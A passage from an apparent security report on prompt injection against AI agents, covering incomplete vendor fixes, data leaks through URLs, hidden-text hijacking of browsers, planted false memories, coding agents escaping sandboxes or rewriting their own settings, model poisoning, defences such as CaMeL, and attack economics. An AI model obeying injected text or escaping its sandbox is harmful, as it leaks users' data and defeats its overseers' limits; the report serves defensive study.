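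In its early form, the check was missing from ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone. OpenAI now says that the check covers its Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) confirms the type of leak and describes the safeguard. An agent may open an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent must try another site or the user gets a warning. It isn't clear how much of this was in place when Radware tested ZombieAgent. The post doesn't mention either of Radware's reports, so the exact dates come only from Radware, which sells protection for agents. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) says OpenAI confirmed the flaw described in that report.

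The new check is stricter, but Embrace The Red notes that small amounts of data could still leak through addresses the crawler already knows, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. OpenAI calls the work "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix".

Perplexity's fixes for an attack on its Comet browser twice proved incomplete. Comet's built-in agent received the text of web pages with nothing separating it from the user's request. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that a hidden comment on a Reddit page could lead the agent to give away access to the user's Perplexity account when the user asked only for a summary. The researchers reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, Perplexity put in a fix on 27 July, and a retest on 28 July found it incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. After publishing on 20 August, the researchers tested again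 and found that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack.

The dates come from Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Comet. The mistaken all-clear on 13 August is easy to understand, though, because a short retest can miss an attack that works only some of the time. Willison (2026) recounts that in October the Brave team demonstrated another attack on Comet, with the hostile text hidden in an image.

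Willison also describes a way around a precaution in Anthropic's Claude. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had found, which blocks the usual way of leaking data. Ayush Paul discovered that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and he used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the hole itself, and it removed Claude's permission to follow those links. Its developer documentation had listed that permission, with a warning about remaining risk, in September 2025, ten months before Willison's post.

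Researchers found all of these bypasses, and they don't report criminals using them. They also leave out any fixes they tested and failed to bypass. Google's 17 variants are stronger evidence in one respect, because attackers had used all of them.

### What counts as the same flaw

When a reworded attack gets past a fix, software developers usually consider the original fix incomplete. Woo and colleagues describe a 2018 flaw in Electron, a tool for building desktop programs. Electron's developers tried to block dangerous web addresses with a list of forbidden terms, but the list did not account for capitalization, so a trivial change of spelling let an address through. The fix was incomplete because a correct check would have handled every spelling.

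That judgement depends on knowing what the program should never do. PraisonAI should never load local code without the owner's permission. OpenAI's link check has a similar rule: the agent must not quietly send out a user's private data in a URL. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent both broke that rule, so it is reasonable to call ZombieAgent the same flaw after an incomplete fix, even though it sent the data out differently.

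For a model weakness, the rule would be that the model follows only the instructions its user would want it to follow. Every successful injection breaks this rule, so all injections are one flaw that nobody has ever fixed. If each new wording counts as a separate flaw, no flaw ever returns. A study's result can therefore depend on how it defines a flaw. The ChatGPT record, for example, can be divided into four rounds of reports, one in 2023, one in 2024 and two in 2025. Three of the four are recurrences if a flaw is defined by the leak it causes, but probably none are if it is defined by the exact wording of the attack.

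Counting attacks by the harm they cause avoids both extremes. Researchers could pick one harm, such as leaking email through a web address, and record how long after each fix someone causes it again. This works for both code and models, although the time will still depend on how hard people try.

Attacks also move between companies. Developers often make the same mistake independently. The file tools in Langroid, Agno and CrewAI could all reach outside their intended folders, and each product needed its own patch and has its own CVE number. Some leaks from commercial agents also share a mistake. According to Willison, the email app Superhuman and Anthropic's Claude Cowork both restricted where data could go, but each allowed a service that an attacker could also use to collect it. These are variants in the usual software sense, and a developer who reads about one can search for the same mistake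 in its own product.

An injection that works unchanged on several companies' models fits that category less well, because the other companies have no faulty check to look for. Each can only test whether its own model follows the injected instructions and then train against them.

Reuse can sometimes help defenders. In 2022, Google saw more cases of separate attackers relying on the same flaw, so one good patch broke several attackers' tools. A model developer could get the same benefit if many attackers depended on one trick, but only if training taught the model to resist the trick itself and not just the wordings used in training.

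## Removing a whole class of flaw by design

PraisonAI's developers had to find and close each unguarded route, and OpenClaw's had to block each new way around the command filter. By contrast, some of the largest gains in software security came from changes that made a whole class of mistake impossible, or at least much less harmful. LlamaIndex's developers made a small change of this kind when they set the database to refuse dangerous actions, however the query was worded. The best-known large cases are SQL injection and memory errors. In both, a good remedy existed for many years before it was widely used.

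### SQL injection

A website that looks up customers by name sends its database a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. If the website builds the command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, an attacker can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the command with a gap where the name goes, and the database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats the visitor's text as a name even if it contains SQL.

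The remedy for SQL injection existed before the attack was widely known. Java's standard database library offered parameterised queries in February 1997, and the hacker magazine *Phrack* described the attack in December 1998. But programmers could still use the unsafe method, so any new query could introduce the flaw. PHP, which runs a large share of websites, gained built-in support for parameterised queries to MySQL databases in 2004, but it kept the older interface, which lacked them, until December 2015.

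David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that SQL injection peaked around 2010. That was 13 years after the remedy appeared in Java. He says a decade of breaches led to better defaults and that the flaw is now rare in websites. It can still do great harm where it survives. In May 2023 a criminal group used it to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations through the file-transfer program MOVEit.

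### Memory errors

Programs in C and C++ manage their own memory, so a small mistake can let an attacker write past the end of the space set aside for data such as a file name. The extra bytes may overwrite the program's record of what to do next. The Morris worm used a flaw like this in 1988 to spread across the early internet.

Defenders began by making the errors harder to exploit. In 1998 researchers released StackGuard, an addition to a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program). StackGuard puts a check value beside that record and stops the program if the value changes. Microsoft added a similar check to its own compiler in 2002. In 2004 Windows began blocking processors from running data as code, and in 2007 Windows Vista started placing parts of programs at unpredictable addresses. These protections stopped most of Codex's exploits in the tests described earlier.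 But the errors remain in the code, and a skilled enough attacker can sometimes get past all the protections.

A memory-safe language removes the errors themselves, because the compiler or the running program checks each use of memory. Such languages are decades old, but most were too slow or unpredictable for the core of an operating system. Rust, which had its first stable release in May 2015, was fast enough. Android began to support it for system code in 2021, and by 2022 most new code in an Android release was in memory-safe languages. Google has published the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors:

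| Year | Share |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Under 20% |

The yearly number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't shrink merely because other flaws became more common.

Google managed this without rewriting most of the old code. In the stock model described earlier, the change of language pushed $r$, the rate at which developers add flaws, towards zero for this class, and the old stock ran down as people found and fixed what was left. The fall from 223 to 85 in three years means the number halved about every 2.2 years, close to the 2.6 years it took to find half of OpenBSD's reported original flaws. Google was also testing its old code more heavily, so the new languages account for only part of the fall. But Android didn't adopt Rust until 33 years after the Morris worm.

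### Why a model has no such boundary

Prompt injection seems to belong to this family too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups it with SQL injection and memory errors because in each case a system treats an attacker's data as commands. Filters for malicious input failed for years to stop SQL injection, and defenders beat it by changing the structure of queries. The paper also favours structural defences for agents.

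David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. A parameterised query separates commands from data, and the database handles the two differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat the CV only as data.

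David C prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a model is "inherently confusable", so developers should expect some injections to work and limit the harm they can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C thinks the job may not suit a language model. David C also warns of a wave of breaches like the one around 2010 if developers put models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

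This argument is strong for models, and it fits the adaptive attacks that beat 12 published defences. It is less decisive for whole agents, because the framework around the model is ordinary code and can enforce a boundary that the model can't. David C recommends that kind of safeguard.

### Putting the boundary in the framework

The most studied design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the university ETH Zurich published in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) both explain it. If a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to a colleague, it works like this:

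1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to the colleague.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. It stores the notes as a value that the planning model can't read.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The code labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
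5. Before each tool call, the code checks the labels against a policy. It might allow an email to an address the user supplied but block one to an address found in the notes.

Hostile text in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. In the email scenario from the attack competition, a plan for checking urgent email would have no step that marks messages as read, so the email about the contract deadline would stay unread. But the model that writes the summary might still leave that email out, and the user could miss the deadline. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only produce misleading text.

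Other designs are easier to add to an existing agent. Progent checks every tool call against rules that limit the agent to what its task needs. A language model writes the rules, and by default it can revise them as results come in. David C passes on a simpler principle from an exchange between Willison and another developer, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading strangers' emails would then have no access to private files. Frameworks can also require a person's approval for consequential actions, or run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a hijacked agent can reach.

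### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use attacks that try to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study, instead tested attacks that tamper with the task the user asked for. In one of its 90 cases, an agent settles a refund dispute. The user has told it to take the amount from the platform's order record, which gives about $900, but the buyer's evidence falsely gives the authorised total as about $1,075.

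The table compares results with no defence and with each design. Narisetty and colleagues supply the original CaMeL figures in the first row.

| Test | Design | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers | CaMeL | None of the kinds it covers | 84% to 77% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL on each of several agents | 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points lower |
| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | CaMeL | 17.0% to 1.3% | 95.3% to 13.3% |
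| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | Progent | 17.0% to 15.4% | 95.3% to 74.9% |
| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | DRIFT's isolator | 17.0% to 6.6% | 95.3% to 98.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent | 25.8% to 4.2% | 45.2% to 27.1% |

CaMeL nearly always stops the attacks, but its cost ranges from 7 percentage points to 82. The tasks probably explain much of this. In the Amazon cases, the agent often has to find an amount or a recipient in the material it retrieves, and the researchers' policies let it use such a value only if it came from a trusted field. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched these policies off, so their 21.6 points measure only the cost of planning without seeing the data. (The planning model has to write code for tool results it will never read, so it needs an exact description of their format in advance.)

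The loss was smaller for better models, averaging 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest of the five that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. But even without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The case for accepting a 13-point loss with these models therefore depends on attacks that the study didn't test.

CaMeL looks safer than it is in the Amazon results, partly because an agent that completes few tasks has fewer chances to do harm. For every 100 tasks completed under attack, there were about 20 successful attacks with no defence, nine with CaMeL and seven with DRIFT's isolator, a language model that finds and removes suspicious text in tool results. This ratio is crude because some attacks succeed in runs where the agent also completes the task. The isolator is also a detector, a kind of defence that adaptive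 attackers have repeatedly beaten. The Amazon team did rewrite some attacks to avoid detection, but those attacks targeted a different detector.

Progent's two results differ because they involve different kinds of attack. Progent cut attacks about sixfold when they required actions outside the task. It did little against attacks like the refund one, which use a tool the task needs and change one value. Its rules blocked three of the 52 such calls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made.

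A parameterised query wouldn't stop the refund attack either, because it makes the database treat the buyer's claim as data but doesn't check whether the claim is true or whether the buyer has the right to set the amount. Agents therefore need more than a separation between instructions and data. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues suggest that the framework should accept each important value only from a source with authority over it.

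Results also depend on how developers adapt a design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested modified versions of CaMeL and Progent and found no clear reduction in attacks from either. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The study limits this conclusion to the versions it tested.

Hardly anyone has tested these designs against attackers who know how they work. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack meant to get Progent's rule-writing model to treat a malicious action as routine. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They warn that making the action look routine may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out. They used one small model and one attack template.

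CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents give each other work. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents were all running CaMeL. One read a database containing a hostile instruction, and a coordinating agent included a summary of the results in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to the attacker. The researchers then sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This stopped every attack in their test, but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

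### Agents that need broad access

Critics are partly right that restricting an agent defeats its purpose, since an agent is useful because it can do many things. If a user asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar, a planning model can write that condition into its program in advance. An attacker can then cause a false calendar entry, but can't make the agent send out files. But if the user says "do whatever this email asks", no useful plan exists until the agent has read the email. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks that must act on untrusted content the deepest open problem for these designs.

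Many agents have much narrower jobs, however. An agent that files expense claims has to read receipts from strangers, but it doesn't need to write to them. Willison's "lethal trifecta" names three properties that are dangerous together: the agent can see private data, it reads text that strangers wrote, and it can pass information to outsiders. Meta's "rule of two" lets an agent have at most two of these in a session without human approval. Ariel Fogel of the firm Pillar Security cautions that some attacks work with only two (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). For instance, an agent that can delete files can do damage without sending anything to outsiders.

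### Approvals that nobody reads

When a design can't decide whether an action is safe, it usually asks the user, as CaMeL does. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious (both numbers are invented). The user will see a malicious request about once every 250 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. Narisetty and colleagues therefore want tests to count how often a design asks for approval, but none of the studies above measured how often people approve without reading.

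Even a careful reader may not see the dangerous part of a request. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker push that part off the screen by padding the request with blank space. An attacker may also bypass approval altogether. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that a single link could create an agent under an employee's account in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. The new agent used the employee's existing permissions and skipped the approval steps.

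Those two are code flaws, which developers can fix. Fatigue is harder to fix, and the best remedy is to ask for approval less often. A framework could let the agent read and draft freely, and have it stop to ask only before it sends money or deletes something.

### Sandboxes with flaws of their own

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that isolate code written by AI. Daytona uses containers, which share the host computer's kernel. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host's kernel, while E2B, microsandbox and Arrakis run small virtual machines with their own kernels. The paper counts how many of 14 features linked to past kernel attacks or container escapes were reachable from inside each sandbox: five for gVisor, seven for E2B, 11 for both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 for Arrakis. A reachable feature doesn't necessarily allow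 an escape, but the range among the three virtual-machine products suggests that the type of sandbox isn't enough to judge a product's security.

Fixes for the underlying isolation software were usually ready on the day a coordinated disclosure became public. The products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. In the exposure formula, $F$ was about zero and $L$ could exceed a year. An owner also can't judge safety by counting CVEs. The software under microsandbox has none, but it lacks the continuous automated testing that might find some.

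An agent may be able to escape a sandbox without breaking it. Adversa AI's digest includes a study of seven sandbox escapes by coding agents such as Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. The agents mostly wrote files inside the permitted area, and trusted programs outside it later ran them. Fogel also describes attacks in which the agent's output changed the sandbox's limits, and others that were easier because the list of approved commands already included the ones the attacker needed.

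The objection is therefore correct, but sandboxes are still useful. A sandbox flaw is usually an ordinary or model-mediated code flaw that affects specific versions and can be patched. The AWS coding tool Kiro, for example, could rewrite its own settings and launch an attacker's tool server after reading hidden text on a web page. The flaw has a CVE number, and version 0.11.130 fixed it. Hidden text can presumably still fool the model, but the model can no longer change the settings that way.

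### Four reports from July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) argues that four pieces of research found the same flaw, in which the model behaves properly but the system around it fails. The four cases are more varied than that, which makes them a useful test of the designs.

| Report | Finding | Design that would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension can fake a user's click and start a task such as reading Gmail | Check that the click is real, and ask before acting |
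| False memories | One email can plant a lasting false note | Track where notes come from, and ask before saving them |
| Poisoned model | Ten training examples made a free model write insecure code | Limit permissions, and review the code |
| Changing connectors | 931 of 2,517 links to outside services changed in six weeks | Freeze permissions until the owner approves more |

Separating instructions from data wouldn't have stopped the Chrome attack, because the fake click reaches Claude as the user's own request. Approval does help, since in the default mode the user still has to click an approval box, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Turning approvals off raises the severity score from 7.7 to 9.6, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026). Anthropic had already limited outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome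 flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that this didn't restrict who could request them. The missing check is an ordinary code flaw, and exploiting it requires a rogue extension in the victim's browser.

False memories are closer to the problem CaMeL addresses, since the agent later treats a stranger's text as its own knowledge. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested such attacks on 56 cases. A single email planted a false memory that went unmentioned in the agent's reply and influenced a later session in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. The attack also remained effective against defences outside the model, so adding such a defence isn't enough by itself. A label on the memory would have to persist into later sessions, and the framework would have to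 act on it.

The poisoned model doesn't fit The Next Web's description, because the flaw is in the model itself. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security firm Semgrep needed about an hour and less than £75 to poison it. CaMeL relies on its planning model being trustworthy, so a poisoned planner could write a harmful program without reading any hostile text. Policy checks might still block some of its tool calls. A sandbox would contain the insecure code only until somebody used that code elsewhere.

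PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* counts changes to connectors, the links between these products and services such as Slack and Dropbox. It describes no attack, and most of the changes were new tools or reworded descriptions, many of them presumably harmless. But 21 connectors that could only read when the study began gained tools that create, edit or delete. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24, four of them marked destructive. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for such changes, says they rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent, so an owner who limited an agent's permissions in May could have had a more powerful agent by July. Requiring new consent could prevent this without any advance in AI, and phones already require it when an app requests a new permission.

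## What attackers gain and what attacks cost

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces both the harm a hijacked agent can do and the money an attacker can make from it. Most criminals can instead exploit thousands of known software flaws, use stolen passwords or trick people into clicking on links. Whether they turn to agents depends on how the profit compares with what they can make from those methods.

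### Why attackers ignore most flaws

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7 in the second half of 2023. The number of newly exploited flaws still rose 10% on the previous half-year, but the number of published CVEs rose 45%.

The 1.4% also counts flaws published months or years earlier that attackers have only now begun to use, so it is not the share of new flaws that they use. VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws equal 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those six months, which implies a total of about 35,000 CVEs. Attackers used roughly 200 of these, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication, and will presumably use others later.

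These rates are low even though exploit code is plentiful. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites another VulnCheck report, which tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws catalogued in 2025. VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of that year's CVEs by the end of the year. Some of the exploit code is AI-generated clutter, and some attacks go undetected. But the paper's main explanation is that attackers take the cheapest reliable route to what they want, which is seldom a new exploit.

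In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) calculate an exploit's value as the number of systems it works on times the revenue from each, minus the cost of the attack. An attacker who already has a working exploit will build another only if it would earn more, after its cost, than the old one still does. One good exploit is usually enough to take over a machine, so a second one for the same version of a program adds few victims. A new exploit becomes attractive once users have updated and the old one has stopped working.

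Allodi and Massacci tested the model on records from the security company Symantec of attacks on more than a million computers between 2009 and 2012. The data covered 120 vulnerabilities in 48 programs. For each version of a program, a single vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks, and attackers took about two years to replace an exploit with a new one. The timing of new exploits depended more on how quickly users updated the software than on when flaws were disclosed.

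A larger analysis, *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), supported the same conclusion. When two attacks on a computer came 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Attackers used two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, an apparent exception, but the second exploit was essentially the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make.

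That exception may be the best guide to prompt injection, where an attacker can often make a new attack by rewording an old one. The rest of the evidence is old and covers only mass attackers, who want as many machines as possible. A spy who wants one company's secrets may pay for an exploit that a mass attacker wouldn't bother to build.

### A break-even calculation

An attack on many targets makes a profit when

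$$N(pV-c) > F$$

Here $N$ is the number of targets the attacker can reach, $p$ is the success rate, $V$ is the gain per success, $c$ is the cost per target and $F$ is the cost of preparation. In the exposure formula, $F$ instead stands for the wait for a fix. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) uses nearly the same model.

Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, each success earns $50 and each target costs 10 cents. The attacker makes an average of 40 cents per target. If preparation costs $20,000, the attacker needs 50,000 targets to break even, but if it costs $200, 500 are enough. The table shows what happens when the other numbers change. (All of them are invented.)

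| Preparation | Success rate | Gain per success | Cost per target | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1% | $50 | $0.10 | 50,000 |
| $200 | 1% | $50 | $0.10 | 500 |
| $200 | 0.5% | $50 | $0.10 | About 1,330 |
| $200 | 0.2% | $50 | $0.10 | Never breaks even |
| $200 | 0.2% | $50 | $0.01 | About 2,220 |
| $200 | 1% | $5 | $0.10 | Never breaks even |

At a success rate of 0.2%, the average gain of 10 cents barely covers the cost per target, so an attacker can't recover the cost of preparation, however many targets they try. A developer who can't remove a weakness from a model may still be able to make attacks on it unprofitable by lowering their success rate. An agent's owner can do the same by limiting the agent's permissions, which lowers the gain. But this protection disappears if attempts get cheaper, as the fifth row shows.

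Low preparation costs also make software with few users worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software. If an attack needs only 500 targets to be profitable, an agent that a company built for a few thousand customers is large enough to be worth attacking.

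Breaking even isn't enough, however, if the attacker could earn more another way. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes growing interest in prompt injection on criminal forums, but little change in what criminals do from day to day. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have too little reason to switch while tricking people still works so well.

### How agents change the numbers

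When a provider fixes a hosted agent centrally, the attack stops working on every customer's agent at once, which limits how many targets the attacker can reach. In the example above, an attacker who reaches 2,000 targets a day makes $800 a day. If the attack cost $20,000 to prepare, the attacker needs 25 days to break even and loses money if the provider stops the attack sooner. An attack that cost $200 to prepare breaks even in six hours, so the provider would have to detect and stop it within that time to make it unprofitable, and do the same for every new version of the attack.

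Quick central fixes therefore strongly deter attacks that take a lot of work to prepare, but do much less to deter attacks that are easy to change. The attackers in Symantec's records could use an exploit for two years because users were slow to update. Faster updates would have forced them to build new exploits more often, repeating all the work each time. An attacker who only has to reword an email can start again with far less effort.

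That can be cheap, though the figures are very rough. The tools that Proofpoint found for sale generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month. In the attack competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, competitors made 8,648 successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 each. By comparison, each Windows exploit in Anthropic's patch test cost about $2,000. But the competitors weren't working only for the money, and many of their attacks were near-copies. A real attacker also has to reach victims, collect what the agents send and turn it into cash, which a subscription doesn't fully cover.

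When companies use the same model, attackers have more targets, because a single text may work on agents at many companies. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an agent, which takes somewhat more preparation but raises the success rate against victims. The cost per target can fall almost to zero when many agents read the same source.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) demonstrated this with agents that trade shares. The main test agent, a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, decided whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks. Ordinary prompt injections changed its decision 14% of the time, and fabricated news changed it 62% of the time. Two false reports of about 30 words each worked on all 15 stocks. A successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. Anyone able to post in public could have planted the text.

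This doesn't show that such attacks make money. An attacker profits only if the agents' trades move the price, which for a large company would take very many agents acting at once. Any changed decision also counted as a success, even one an attacker wouldn't have wanted. Some fakes also stopped working after small edits. Removing a named source or the word "BREAKING" cut one report's success rate from 100% to zero, although the false claim stayed the same.

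### What prices and bounties measure

Published exploit prices describe several different transactions, so they don't directly measure what it costs to prepare an attack. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes the defect in the code, the exploit that uses it, the chain of exploits needed for a complete attack, and the access that results, each of which has its own price. What a buyer will pay depends on the expected benefit from lasting access, minus costs such as maintaining the exploit and the risk of exposure.

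Advertised offers also differ from completed sales. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) treats leaked invoices and government disclosures as stronger evidence than press reports, and labels brokers' offers and forum listings as such. It includes a reported $900,000 payment to the company Azimuth in the San Bernardino case, in which the FBI needed access to a dead gunman's iPhone. It also includes a $30,000 listing for an exploit against FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls.

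The other software prices in the table below come from ForkLog and SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek also reports the maximum reward for flaws in OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) lists the reward for jailbreaks.

| What is for sale or reported | Price | What the price measures |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone takeover that needs no click | Up to $7 million | An offer from the broker Crowdfense |
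| Full takeover of a phone | Up to $20 million | An older offer from the Russian broker Operation Zero |
| Access to one iPhone | $900,000 | A reported sale |
| Exploit for a firewall | $30,000 | A seller's asking price |
| Five-flaw attack on Android | $605,000 | A bounty that Google paid in 2022 |
| Hijacking of an OpenAI agent | Up to $7,500 | A bounty on offer |
| Universal jailbreak of OpenAI's biology safeguards | $50,000 | A bounty on offer, up from $25,000 |
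| Tools for writing prompt injections | From about $150 a month | Sellers' asking prices |

Brokers such as Crowdfense and Operation Zero typically sell flaws to governments and other institutional buyers without telling the developer. Their customers pay for secrecy and exclusive use against a few valuable targets, so the prices are weak evidence about mass crime. The highest offers may also be partly advertising. CPO Magazine quotes Ellis, founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, calling the $20 million offer "irrationally high".

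A bounty is what a developer will pay to hear about a flaw. Researchers may accept less than a broker would pay because reporting the flaw to the developer is legal, earns them a reputation and keeps it away from spies. The gap between $7 million for a phone exploit and $7,500 for a way to hijack an agent therefore doesn't show that the phone exploit is about a thousand times as dangerous.

Attackers make heavy use of some of the cheaper exploits. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that Crowdfense prices flaws in network edge devices, such as firewalls, much lower than other exploits. Yet CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that these devices accounted for almost 14% of the newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026. A low price can mean that nobody wants an exploit or that exploits are easy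 to get. Easy supply is at least a plausible explanation for prompt injection, since a buyer can't expect exclusive use of a trick that others can reinvent, and a model update may stop it from working.

OpenAI also pays for a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule spares OpenAI most of the work of reproducing unreliable attacks. But an attack with a 5% success rate would not qualify, even though it would earn the attacker in the earlier example $2.40 per target, six times as much as the original attack.

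OpenAI's $50,000 reward is for finding one jailbreak that defeats a whole set of biosafety tests, not for hijacking an agent. OpenAI doubled the reward in July 2026, which may mean that such jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that the company is now more worried about them.

### Real attacks on AI products

The best-documented harm comes from attacks on code and badly secured servers. VulnCheck counted 28 newly exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026, almost 6% of its total, and saw attackers use 10 of them against its decoys. Intruders who exploited two Langflow flaws stole credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. They also installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. These targets were decoys, so nobody lost customer data, but the attacks show what intruders want from such systems.

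Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes similar thefts from real victims. A campaign called Bissa Scanner took login details for AI services from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had left exposed online. AI accounts were the most common type of credential stolen, and criminals resell this access to people who want to use a model at someone else's expense. Another campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, took over unsecured computer clusters running AI workloads and used them to mine cryptocurrency. Neither campaign needed to trick a model, and for now much of the gain from attacking AI products seems to come from access and computing power that attackers can steal by familiar methods.

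Researchers have also found thousands of prompt injections on the web, but few look like serious crime. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. Site operators had placed 81% of these injections themselves. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which about 4,000 tried to protect a site's content from AI, 3,000 tried to identify bots and 1,500 tried to improve or damage a reputation. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

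Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. These rates roughly indicate how often crude, untargeted attacks succeed, and an attacker who adapts to a particular agent can do much better. Many of the instructions would have earned nobody anything even when they worked. For example, the most common template told the model to return random numbers.

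Google searched the same public archive, Common Crawl, and found mostly pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep bots out. A small number of injections were designed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and some looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the growth may be from a very low base. The archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. Neither study could cover hostile emails or shared documents, which may matter more for agents with access to private data.

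Check Point Research monitors text sent to AI products, and its detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Detections of short ones stayed fairly stable. The company considers this consistent with more indirect injection, since hostile instructions in documents and web pages tend to arrive in long blocks of text. But it notes that agents were also reading more long documents by then. Longer texts also have more chances to set off a false alarm. The figure counts detections, so it doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

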